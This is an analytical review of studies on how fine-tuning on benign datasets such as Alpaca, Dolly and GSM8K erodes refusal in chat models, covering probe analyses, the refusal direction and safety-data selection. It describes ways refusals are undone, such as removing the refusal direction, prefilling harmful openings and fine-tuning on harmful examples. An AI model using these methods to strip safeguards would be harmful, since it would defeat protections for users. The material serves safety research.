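A developer who doesn't score individual examples still has to choose between whole datasets. Cao and colleagues tested how this choice affects refusal by fine-tuning eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five datasets of ordinary, benign data:

- Alpaca and Dolly, the two general collections of everyday instructions.
- Code-Alpaca, a collection of programming instructions.
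- GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems.
- MedQA, a set of questions from medical exams.

The study used one LoRA recipe for 120 runs, with three seeds for every pair of model and dataset. Each of these runs made 200 updates on batches of eight, so it trained on 1,600 examples. Another 18 runs updated all the parameters of two of the models, for a total of 138 runs.

They then gave each model 288 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. A judge model sorted the answers into refusals, deflections (such as a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text. The table shows harmful compliance in the LoRA runs, averaged over the three seeds.

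| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 46.9% | 45.2% | 38.9% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 25.6% | 28.3% | 28.4% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 65.7% | 49.5% | 82.5% | 23.7% | 24.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 20.6% | 14.1% | 14.5% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 23.0% | 38.2% | 9.0% | 28.4% | 0.3% |
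| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 20.6% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 17.0% | 19.0% | 15.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7% | 19.3% | 15.2% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The last model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Cao and colleagues count it separately from the other seven. They define a run as weakening refusal if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs of the seven main models, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. GSM8K did so in three, all with OLMo 2, and MedQA in none.

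In seven of the eight models, every run on Alpaca, Dolly or Code-Alpaca ended with higher harmful compliance than every run on GSM8K or MedQA. But the order among the first three datasets depends on the model. Code-Alpaca raised harmful compliance more than any other dataset in Ministral, but much less than Alpaca or Dolly in OLMo 2, so a developer can't assume that the safest of the three for one model will be the safest for another.

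### What sets the two groups apart?

Cao and colleagues call the first three datasets instruction-style and the other two task-style. Eiras and colleagues had earlier found that this division matters for safety. The labels describe the difference but not its cause. Code-Alpaca covers only programming, so a narrow subject doesn't seem to preserve a model's refusals.

The wording of the prompts may matter more. Many harmful test requests are commands to write, list or explain something, and so are many of the instructions in Alpaca. Maths word problems and exam questions look different. A model trained on GSM8K might learn a new way of answering word problems but keep its old way of answering commands. A researcher could test this by rewording the GSM8K problems as Alpaca-style commands and leaving the solutions unchanged.

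The recipe doesn't equalise the number of response tokens across datasets, so differences in answer length could also affect the results. A low figure for MedQA shows that the model didn't comply, but not necessarily that it refused. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions sometimes answer a harmful request with a single letter, and the judge used here would probably class such an answer as incoherent.

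### Why maths did more damage in 2024

In the 2024 experiments, random GSM8K problems weakened refusal much more than random Alpaca examples did. The two studies differ in almost every part of the design:

| | He and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Eight newer models |
| Examples | 100, shown five times | 1,600 |
| Updates | 25 | 200 |
| Parameters trained | All | LoRA |
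| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Harmful compliance, Alpaca | 13.0% | 17.0% to 65.7% |
| Harmful compliance, GSM8K | 41.0% | 0.3% to 28.4% |

The 28-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2024 maths results varied a lot between runs, but the gap is still about three standard errors.

The amount of training also cannot explain the reversal by itself. Training the models harder or more gently should have moved both figures in the same direction, but Alpaca generally did more damage in the newer study and GSM8K did less. The explanation has to involve something that affects the two datasets differently.

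The choice of model could have that effect. Newer models are much better at maths than Llama 2, so the written solutions are probably closer to what they would write themselves, and training on them probably changes the models less. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own answers did little damage. For Alpaca, there is some direct evidence from Guo and colleagues, who partly repeated the 2024 experiment with different requests and a different judge. Random Alpaca examples did far more damage to Llama 3.1 than they had to Llama 2.

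OLMo 2 is a problem for this explanation. Its developers had already trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, often maths problems, yet fine-tuning on GSM8K raised its compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 points. The style of GSM8K's solutions may still have been unusual for it, but nobody has shown this.

Full fine-tuning is another possible cause. Cao and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 8B on the three instruction-style datasets but not on GSM8K or MedQA, so we can't tell from their results whether fine-tuning on maths is safe for newer models in general or only with LoRA. Repeating the 2024 maths experiment on Llama 3.1 and using the newer recipe on Llama 2 would separate the effect of the model from that of the training.

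### Do the models forget what is harmful?

A fine-tuned model might comply with harmful requests because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggested forgetting as a possible cause in 2023 but didn't test it. Alternatively, the model might still make the distinction but refuse less often. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so Cao and colleagues looked at the models' internal states.

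They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal state:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the internal state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. They fitted a separate probe for each layer of each original model, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, so that the harmful ones would score higher. They then tested the probes on 576 other requests.

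They then applied the same probes, without refitting them, to the fine-tuned models. This tests whether the distinction can still be read in the same way as before. A newly fitted probe could find the distinction wherever fine-tuning had moved it, so it would show only that the distinction was still somewhere in the internal state.

The probes read two positions. One is the last token of the user's request, where the model has processed everything the user wrote. The other is the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that a program adds to mark whose turn it is. There, the model computes the first token of its answer.

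To measure how well a probe separates the two kinds of request, Cao and colleagues use

d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / standard deviation

and divide the result for the fine-tuned model by the result for the original. They call this ratio retention. Suppose harmful requests originally average 10 and harmless ones 0, with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 10. After fine-tuning, the harmful average falls to 5.3 and the standard deviation rises to 1.3. The new d′ is about 4.1, which gives a retention of 0.41. These proportions match the median changes at the second position in the runs that weakened refusal.

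| | Last token of the request | Last token before the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median retention, refusal kept | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Median retention, refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Harmful requests missed at the original cut-off, refusal weakened | At most 3% | 39% (median) |
| Rank correlation between retention and the rise in harmful compliance | 0.16 | −0.87 |

The separation remained at the end of the request in all 138 models. One Ministral model complied with 91.7% of harmful requests after training on Code-Alpaca, yet its retention at that position was 1.03. Forgetting would have lowered retention there, most of all in models that complied with so many harmful requests.

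In the runs that weakened refusal, the internal states at the end of the request typically moved by about half the distance between the averages for harmful and harmless requests. But this movement left the gap between the two along the probe's direction intact.

Just before the answer, the scores of harmful requests moved towards those of harmless ones, while the harmless scores didn't change. The remaining gap was smaller where compliance with harmful requests had risen more, with an overall correlation of −0.87. Differences between models don't explain this correlation, because it also held within single models, ranging from −0.93 to −0.69.

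The same relation appears between individual requests. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the requests that a fine-tuned model answered had a median of 0.39 just before the answer, compared with 0.62 for those it refused. At the end of the request, the answered ones were still at 0.95. The original model's scores were poor at predicting which requests the fine-tuned model would answer, so the answered requests weren't mainly borderline cases from the start.

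However, a low score doesn't always mean the model complied. After training on Alpaca, Llama 3.1's score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but its response still advised against doing so.

### How far the probe results can be trusted

Fine-tuning always trains the model to produce the first token of an answer, so it should cause some change at the second position, just before the answer. As a control, Cao and colleagues fitted probes for whether a request was long or short. Retention for length at this position was 0.72 where the model kept refusing and 0.58 where refusal weakened. Fine-tuning therefore disturbs many kinds of information there, but the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrinks much more when refusal weakens.

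They also fitted new probes to each fine-tuned model, which raised retention just before the answer from 0.38 to 0.67 in the runs that weakened refusal. So about half of the loss seems to be information that moved within the internal state, and the rest is a reduction in separation that a new linear probe can't recover.

A bigger concern is that the harmful test requests come from two safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca, so a probe could partly be detecting the style of a dataset. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate even in the original models. Where refusal had weakened, median retention on these requests was 0.84 at the end of the request and 0.46 just before the answer. The two positions still differ, but on unfamiliar requests some of the distinction between harmful and harmless may be lost at the first position too.

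A probe also shows only what a classifier can read from a model's internal state, not what the model uses. For example, a model's internal state might contain two numbers that are both 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but only the second affects the answer. If fine-tuning set the second number to 0 for every request, the model would stop refusing, but a probe on the first number would still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly.

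Retention fell sooner than harmful compliance rose, which is weak evidence that the fall contributed to the rise. In the first-seed runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention just before the answer had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 updates, close to its final value of 0.45. Harmful compliance had risen only 9 points by then, compared with 22 at the end. However, some other change could have caused both, with its effect on retention appearing earlier.

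### The direction that controls refusal

Stronger evidence about cause comes from experiments that change internal states and observe the effect. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtract a model's average internal state on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They call the result, r, the refusal direction. To remove it from an internal state h, they compute

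h − (h · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. After they did this at every layer and token, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answered many of them. Adding r made models refuse harmless requests.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that this direction differs from the model's assessment of harm. Internal states at the end of a request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the template cluster by whether the model will refuse.

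To test the difference, Zhao, Huang and colleagues added a question to each harmless request asking whether it could cause harm. Pushing the model's internal states along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same push makes the model refuse requests without the added question.

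Cao and colleagues measured both directions in their fine-tuned models. Where refusal had weakened, the harmfulness direction retained all of its original separation, but the refusal direction retained only 43%. The refusal direction is known to control refusals in unmodified models, so this loss plausibly makes the fine-tuned models comply. Confirming this would require restoring the lost separation in a fine-tuned model and checking whether the refusals return, which Cao and colleagues leave to future work.

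If a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but no longer refuses them, the fault must lie in the link between recognition and refusal. Guo and colleagues had proposed this explanation, and *DataShield* reported a similar pattern in a single model. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* used another method and reached a compatible conclusion. It found that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss on harmful content, which suggests that training moves safety behaviour elsewhere in the parameters instead of erasing it. Guo and colleagues also consider the choice of examples less important, but the results for GSM8K and MedQA count against that, because some datasets left refusal nearly intact under the same recipe and others didn't.

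A single refusal direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect on how often it refused. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals in which a model says it lacks an ability.

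### Safety training and the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) may explain why the change appears just before the answer. It argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this fell to 5.4% when the researchers made each of its answers begin with "I cannot fulfill".

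Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making such openings likely. Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the predictions of models with and without safety training, token by token, on harmful answers, and found that they differed most at the first few tokens. This leaves a weakness. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models often continued it, and the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

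*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. A model tends to continue a text consistently, so once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training assigns the rest a fairly high probability. The later tokens therefore have small losses and gradients, and most of the learning happens at the start of the answer. Each further update repeats this pattern.

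The same concentration makes refusals easy to undo. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples and found that the first few tokens had the largest losses and gradients. Harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six. Although this experiment used openly harmful data, the researchers argue in the 2024 preprint of the same paper that shallow safety training probably explains the damage from benign data too.

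The probe results fit this account, because the separation shrinks at exactly the position where the model computes its first token. But the account doesn't explain why the openings learned from Alpaca spread to harmful requests while those learned from maths problems usually don't. GSM8K and MedQA answers also begin with something other than a refusal, yet training on them left refusal nearly intact in almost every model. The similarity in wording between Alpaca instructions and harmful requests is one possible reason for the difference.

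Safety training can also be designed to change a model's predictions over more tokens. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model assesses the request before deciding how to respond, and training changes its predictions throughout that assessment. Ordinary fine-tuning might weaken such a model's safety less, or might teach it to skip the assessment. When Cao and colleagues applied their recipe to a model that reasons before it answers, training on the instruction-style datasets similarly made it almost stop reasoning. They excluded this model from their main results, which therefore provide little evidence about how refusal changes in reasoning models.

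### How much do seeds matter?

Refusal rates varied between runs that differed only in their seed. For a given model and dataset, the median gap between the highest and lowest of three seeds was 5 points, and the largest was 26. In four of the 40 pairs of model and dataset, some runs met the 10-point standard for weakened refusal and others didn't.

Qwen3 14B had the largest gap. Its harmful compliance after training on Code-Alpaca was 13.2%, 35.8% and 10.1% with the three seeds, compared with 21.5%, 16.3% and 24.0% for Alpaca. Code-Alpaca was far more damaging than Alpaca with the second seed but less damaging with the other two, so a researcher who ran only one seed would reach a conclusion that depended on which seed it was.

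This variation is too small to explain the difference between instruction-style and task-style data, but it could account for many of the differences between similar datasets and several of the gains from the filtering scores in the previous section.

Some of the variation could come from the data. Each run used only about 3% of Alpaca, and Cao and colleagues don't say whether each seed drew a different 1,600 examples. If it did, their figures combine the effect of the chosen examples with the effect of randomness in training. Running several seeds on the same 1,600 examples, and one seed on several different draws, would separate the two effects.

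### Are poor training settings to blame?

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that models often stop refusing because of poor training settings, and that developers can largely avoid this without filtering or adding data. The researchers fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes. They also varied gradient accumulation, which combines several batches into one update. Since a low learning rate might preserve refusal merely by teaching the model less, they gave runs with lower rates more passes over the data.

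The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that contained no refusal phrase.

| Training data | Ordinary settings | Best settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolly | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Alpaca | 18.5% | 8.1% |

Better training settings removed about 70% of the harmful compliance for Dolly and 56% for Alpaca. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general instruction-following, rose for Dolly and fell slightly for Alpaca, so the models weren't safer just because they had failed to learn. This is good evidence that some of the damage blamed on ordinary data depends on avoidable training choices.

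With Dolly, however, the best settings still left harmful compliance at 13.3% in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 18.3% in Microsoft's Phi-3. The Llama model's score on elaborate but harmless prompts fell from 80.5 to 74.8, possibly because it refused more of them. The paper's tables also don't show how much the results varied across random seeds. If the researchers chose the best settings using the same harmful requests they report results on, some of the improvement may be luck.

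The same paper provides the strongest evidence that data matters. Kim and colleagues also trained the Llama model on ORCA, a collection of detailed explanations written by GPT-4. Harmful compliance was 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.2% with 50,000, so choosing ORCA increased refusals more than tuning the settings did. The researchers checked whether ORCA resembled a safety dataset, but the similarity was too low to be a likely explanation for the low compliance. The ORCA models also scored higher on MT-Bench than those trained on Dolly and Alpaca samples of about the same size.

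LoRA can also limit the damage. On Dolly, it reduced the Llama 2 model's harmful compliance from 16.0% to 3.7%. Cao and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, averaged here over the three instruction-style datasets:

| Model | Before | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 43.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 27.4% | 52.0% |

The full fine-tuning runs used a lower learning rate, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The two judges also agreed less often on the fully fine-tuned models, whose answers were less fluent. Still, the table shows that LoRA doesn't reliably preserve refusal behaviour.

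Kim and colleagues propose a further remedy, which is to keep a running average of the parameters during training:

new average = m × old average + (1 − m) × current parameters

Keeping a moving average of the model's parameters during fine-tuning reduced harmful compliance on Dolly to 2.7%. The paper's explanation is that the average retains the original model's parameters, but the formula doesn't support that. This result came from setting m, the weight on the previous average, to 0.25, which leaves the original parameters with a weight of about one in a million after ten updates. Updating the average less often would preserve them for longer, yet it gave worse results. The method may well work, but either the code differs from the formula or the explanation is wrong.

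Kim and colleagues also base their case for training settings on the idea of a safety basin, a region of parameter space within which a model keeps refusing harmful requests. Large or unstable updates can move the model out of this region. When they added random noise to a model's parameters, refusal disappeared well before general ability did. Noise contains no training examples, so a model can lose refusal without learning anything harmful from its data.

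But the basin is narrower in some directions than in others. *AsFT* found that moving the parameters along the line between a model's versions with and without safety training preserved refusal, while moving at right angles to that line quickly destroyed it. The data largely determines the direction of an update, and the settings largely determine its size. In the one-step rule from the first section, the update is −ηg, where the developer sets η and the examples determine g. Any dataset is safe for a while if η is small enough, but a large η magnifies the differences between datasets.

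That leaves open whether the five datasets would still differ if each had its own best settings. A fair test would choose the training settings for each dataset using one set of harmful requests, then measure refusal on another. It would also compare models that had learned their tasks equally well, because a dataset can look safe when the model has learned little from it.

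## Selection in one training stage and behaviour after the next

Developers tune language models in stages. A company may train a model on general conversations and then on refusals, and a customer may later fine-tune it to summarise messages. Each stage starts from the previous stage's parameters. Two sets of safety data could therefore produce models that refuse equally often at first and differ only after a customer trains them further. Most of the experiments described so far would not detect this difference, because they measured behaviour straight after training on the selected data.

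Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a delayed effect in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They varied the safety data, kept the later fine-tuning the same, and tested whether refusals last longer when the safety data is unlike the fine-tuning data.

### A cluster of lists

The idea came from a preliminary experiment on harmless data. Earlier work by He and colleagues had found damaging examples by comparing them with harmful ones, and many of the damaging examples were lists. Hsiung and colleagues tried to do without the harmful reference data. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters according to the examples' internal states in Llama-2-7B-Chat, then fine-tuned the model on 100 random examples from a cluster of requests for lists (such as three tips for staying healthy). They did the same with a cluster from Dolly.

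| Training data | Harmful compliance, Alpaca | Harmful compliance, Dolly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 examples closest to harmful data | 40.7% | 52.3% |
| 100 examples from one cluster | 56.3% | 68.7% |

Harmful compliance was 0% before fine-tuning and 75.0% after training on 100 openly harmful examples.

They conclude that the damage comes from similarity among the training examples, not from the list format. A plausible reason is that similar examples push the model much more consistently in one direction. In a batch of 20 examples whose gradients all have length one, the average gradient has length 0.22 if the gradients are at right angles to each other, and 0.72 if each pair has a cosine of 0.5.

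But the experiment can't separate similarity from format. The Dolly examples the paper prints also have list-like answers, such as the names of the four oceans. Other Alpaca clusters contained maths and code, but the paper gives no results for training on them.

### Building similar and dissimilar safety data

For the main experiment, Hsiung and colleagues needed control over the safety data, which companies rarely publish. They started from the Llama-2-7B base model and trained it on 52,000 conversations from a dataset called UltraChat, mixed with safety examples. The safety pool contained 7,774 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, with responses written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. They chose subsets as follows:

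1. Record the final internal state at the last token of every response, both in the safety pool and in the later fine-tuning data. The model they used for this had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training.
2. Score each safety example by its average cosine similarity to all the later examples.
3. Keep the highest-scoring 1,000 or 5,000 as the high-similarity subset and the lowest-scoring 1,000 or 5,000 as the low-similarity subset. A random subset of the same size is the baseline.

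The larger subsets overlap substantially. Two sets of 5,000 examples from a pool of 7,774 must share at least 2,226, so nearly half of the "high-similarity" data is also in the "low-similarity" data.

Within each stage, the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of passes stayed the same across subsets. The subsets also had equal numbers of safety examples, though the paper doesn't report matching their length. The later stage used Alpaca, SAMSum (16,000 messenger conversations with summaries), 100 examples from the list cluster, or 100 openly harmful examples. The table shows harmful compliance on HEx-PHI for the 7-billion-parameter model.

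| Safety data | Before later training | After Alpaca | After SAMSum | After lists | After harmful data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% | 79.0% | 75.3% |
| 1,000, high similarity | 21.7% | 48.3% | 55.0% | 78.3% | 76.7% |
| 1,000, random | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% | 77.0% | 76.3% |
| 1,000, low similarity | 21.3% | 45.3% | 47.7% | 76.7% | 76.3% |
| 5,000, high similarity | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% | 74.3% | 67.0% |
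| 5,000, random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% | 72.7% | 66.7% |
| 5,000, low similarity | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% | 69.7% | 64.0% |

Models trained on the three subsets of each size complied with harmful requests at almost the same rate at first. After later training on Alpaca or SAMSum, the low-similarity model's compliance rate was three to seven percentage points lower than the high-similarity model's. The amount of safety data mattered more. Using the whole pool instead of 1,000 random examples lowered harmful compliance after Alpaca training by 24 percentage points. Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama 3.1, where the version with more refusal training lost less of its refusal behaviour when trained on the same harmless data.

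Most of the gaps between subsets are too small to trust individually. Judging by the percentages, there were about 300 test requests, so a five-point gap is 15 requests, and the paper reports no repeat runs with different seeds. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, changing only the seed typically made a five-point difference.

The direction of the gaps is much harder to attribute to chance. Hsiung and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger Llama 2, two Gemma 2 models and a small Qwen3 model. Across all five models, including the original, the high-similarity subset led to more harmful compliance than the low-similarity one in 35 of 36 comparisons, by 5.8 points on average. The exception is the 7-billion-parameter Llama trained on 5,000 safety examples and then on harmful data. Low-similarity data also led to less harmful compliance than random data in 34 of the 36 comparisons.

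Adding safety examples to the later training didn't remove the difference. When the added examples equalled 3% of Alpaca's size, harmful compliance fell to 27.7% for the model with 5,000 high-similarity examples and to 17.3% for the model with 5,000 low-similarity ones.

### Less durable, or weaker from the start?

Before later training, the three subsets produce equally safe models for the smaller Llama but not for most of the others, contrary to the paper's summary diagram. The table gives the average difference in harmful compliance between the high- and low-similarity models, in percentage points.

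| Model | Gap before later training | Gap after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −0.8 | 3.9 |

Llama 2 13B and Gemma 2 9B learned refusal less well from the high-similarity data, and later training hardly changed the gap. The other three models give better evidence that similarity makes refusals less durable, although the gap is small in two of them.

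To explain the result, Hsiung and colleagues propose that safety training stores refusal in particular internal representations. In their account, when later training data activate the same representations, their gradients update the same weights and overwrite the refusals stored there.

The one-step rule gives a simple version of this argument. For the weights of a model's output layer, the dot product of the gradients at two tokens splits into two factors:

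g′ · g = (h′ · h)(e′ · e)

Here h and h′ are the final internal states at the two tokens, and e and e′ are the prediction errors (the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer). The more alike the internal states are, the more a later example affects a refusal. The errors determine whether it strengthens or weakens the refusal, so similarity alone doesn't imply damage. The start of an answer determines whether a model refuses, so the internal states there probably matter most, but Hsiung and colleagues measured similarity at the end.

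Their direct test of the explanation is weak. They tracked the 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on harmful data:

| Updates | High similarity | Random | Low similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 21.7% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| 5 | 73.3% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 77.7% | 78.0% | 75.3% |
| 15 | 83.3% | 80.0% | 78.0% |
| 20 | 82.0% | 79.3% | 79.0% |

The paper describes the high-similarity model as degrading faster and settling at a higher level, but the gap is only two to five points, and the paper's settings imply a run of 25 updates. In the main results, measured after training, the same three models differ by 0.3 points.

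A rival explanation is that the high-similarity subset covers fewer kinds of request, partly because of how it was selected. A safety example's average cosine similarity to the later data depends only on how closely it aligns with the average direction of those data. If two examples each have a cosine of 0.7 with that direction and nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is 0.49. For two examples with a cosine of 0.2, it is 0.04. High-scoring examples therefore tend to resemble one another, and a model trained on them may learn to refuse some kinds of request well but barely learn to refuse others.

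Narrow coverage would explain why several high-similarity models were less safe from the start. It doesn't obviously explain the smaller Llama, where the gap appeared only later, unless models also lose their refusals of poorly covered requests first. Hsiung and colleagues mention narrowness as part of the reason that similar data produce fragile refusals, but they don't test it separately from overlap.

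Changing the later dataset could distinguish the two explanations. If overlap is responsible, safety data chosen for their similarity to Alpaca should be fragile under Alpaca but not especially fragile under SAMSum. If coverage is responsible, they should be fragile under both. The paper reports only the matched pairs.

Safety training normally comes before anyone knows what a customer will train on, so Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a provider keep several safety-trained models and offer each customer the one whose safety data least resemble the customer's. They also advise keeping safety data private so that an attacker can't construct similar data.

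### Pharmacist

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, drop the assumption that the developer knows the later data. Their method learns a weight for each safety example by simulating an attack. The simulation uses 200 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a safe one:

1. Train the model briefly on the weighted safety data, which gives parameters θ(w).
2. Take one step of size α towards the harmful answers: θ′ = θ(w) − α∇L_harm(θ(w)).
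3. Adjust the weights w to lower L_safe(θ′), the loss on the safe answers after the attack.

The developer then keeps the examples with the largest weights. Computing step 3 exactly would take a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues simplify it so that the adjustment depends on the dot product between a safety example's gradient and the gradient of L_safe in the attacked model. Pharmacist is therefore a form of gradient matching, like SEAL, but it favours examples that would help a model whose refusals an attack has already weakened.

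They tested it on two pools of safety data, keeping 5,000 of 11,604 examples from BeaverTails and 2,500 of 5,018 from RepNoise-Refusal. After safety training, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples, either all from GSM8K or with 10% replaced by harmful data. The table shows harmful compliance on BeaverTails test prompts. "Least similar" is the low-similarity rule, which Hsiung and colleagues had released in a June 2025 preprint.

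| Safety data | BeaverTails, then maths only | BeaverTails, then 10% harmful | RepNoise-Refusal, then maths only | RepNoise-Refusal, then 10% harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole pool | 57.5% | 62.5% | 2.3% | 19.1% |
| Random | 59.7% | 65.1% | 3.4% | 26.5% |
| Least similar | 76.0% | 78.2% | 4.9% | 23.2% |
| Pharmacist | 55.7% | 61.3% | 2.2% | 21.4% |

Pharmacist beat random selection in all four columns and roughly matched training on the whole pool with less than half of the data. It also beat random selection on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, and when combined with four other safety-training methods. But the choice of pool mattered far more. After later training on maths alone, models previously trained on BeaverTails complied with more than half of the harmful requests, compared with at most 5% for those previously trained on RepNoise-Refusal.

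The advantage over random selection, about four points on BeaverTails, is no larger than the effect of changing Pharmacist's settings. Results ranged from 61.3% to 66.3% as the attack step α varied, and Liu and colleagues report the main results at the best value, 0.1. In their simplified formula, the adjustment to the weights is also multiplied by 1 − α. The adjustment is therefore zero at α = 1, and the selector should learn nothing, yet that setting gave 63.9%, better than α = 0.01 or α = 0.5. Either the code differs from the formula or differences of a few points are mostly noise. The paper doesn't report runs with repeated seeds, which would settle this.

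Selecting the data took 3.87 hours and saved 1.72 hours of safety training, so it would save time overall only if a developer reused the selected data for at least three models.

### Why the low-similarity rule failed

The poor result for low-similarity data contradicts Hsiung and colleagues, who found that the same rule nearly always beat random selection. The most likely reason is that the two studies used different answers in their safety data. Hsiung and colleagues replaced the BeaverTails answers with responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refuses reliably. Liu and colleagues say the BeaverTails data they used contains low-quality examples. If some of those answers partly comply with the request, a rule based only on similarity could easily select them.

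Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, provide evidence that the choice of safety examples affects how often a fine-tuned model complies with harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on seven ordinary tasks and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. Harmful compliance averaged 20.2% without safety examples, 7.5% with random examples from the Aegis dataset, and 59.2% with random examples from BeaverTails, many of which evidently teach the model to comply. Choosing the BeaverTails examples whose refusals differed most from what the model would have said lowered the average to 13.7%.

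The same experiments give some indirect support to the coverage explanation. Adding more Aegis examples sometimes raised harmful compliance again. The researchers think this may be because the chosen examples cover too few kinds of risk.

Liu and colleagues may also have measured similarity differently. They report that the low-similarity selection took about 20 seconds and 0.73 gigabytes of memory, far too little to run a 7-billion-parameter model in the usual way. Hsiung and colleagues needed five to ten minutes. The later tasks and test requests also differed, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the choice of test requests can change the conclusion.

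### Selectors that win now and lose later

Safety data are one case of a more general problem. In *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026) ask whether a selector that gives the best results in one stage leaves the model worse at learning the next. The same group had previously audited selectors within a single stage. Here they train a model in successive stages on general instructions, maths, code, reasoning and safety, selecting 25% of the data each time.

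The paper compares the familiar selectors with one that combines usefulness and diversity, and with its own method, Long-Horizon Aware Selection (LHAS). LHAS adds rewards for covering new skills and for helping on a small sample of possible future tasks, and a penalty for repeatedly choosing the same kind of example. In the table, early learning is the model's performance at the start of the next stage, and forgetting is the average drop from its best earlier scores. The long-term score combines final performance, early learning, forgetting and performance on unfamiliar tests.

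| Selector | Current stage | Early learning | Forgetting | Long-term score | Concentration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest gradients | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Usefulness and diversity | 62.0 | 0.62 | 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| LHAS | 61.4 | 0.67 | 3.9 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Quality | 61.1 | 0.57 | 7.5 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Diversity | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
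| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 | 0.59 | 0.31 |

Selecting examples with the largest gradients ranked first in the current stage but last in the long term, while random selection rose from last to fourth. The selector that combines usefulness and diversity ranked second on both measures, so the reversal isn't universal. LHAS has an unfair advantage in the comparison because it has access to a sample of possible future tasks and the other methods don't.

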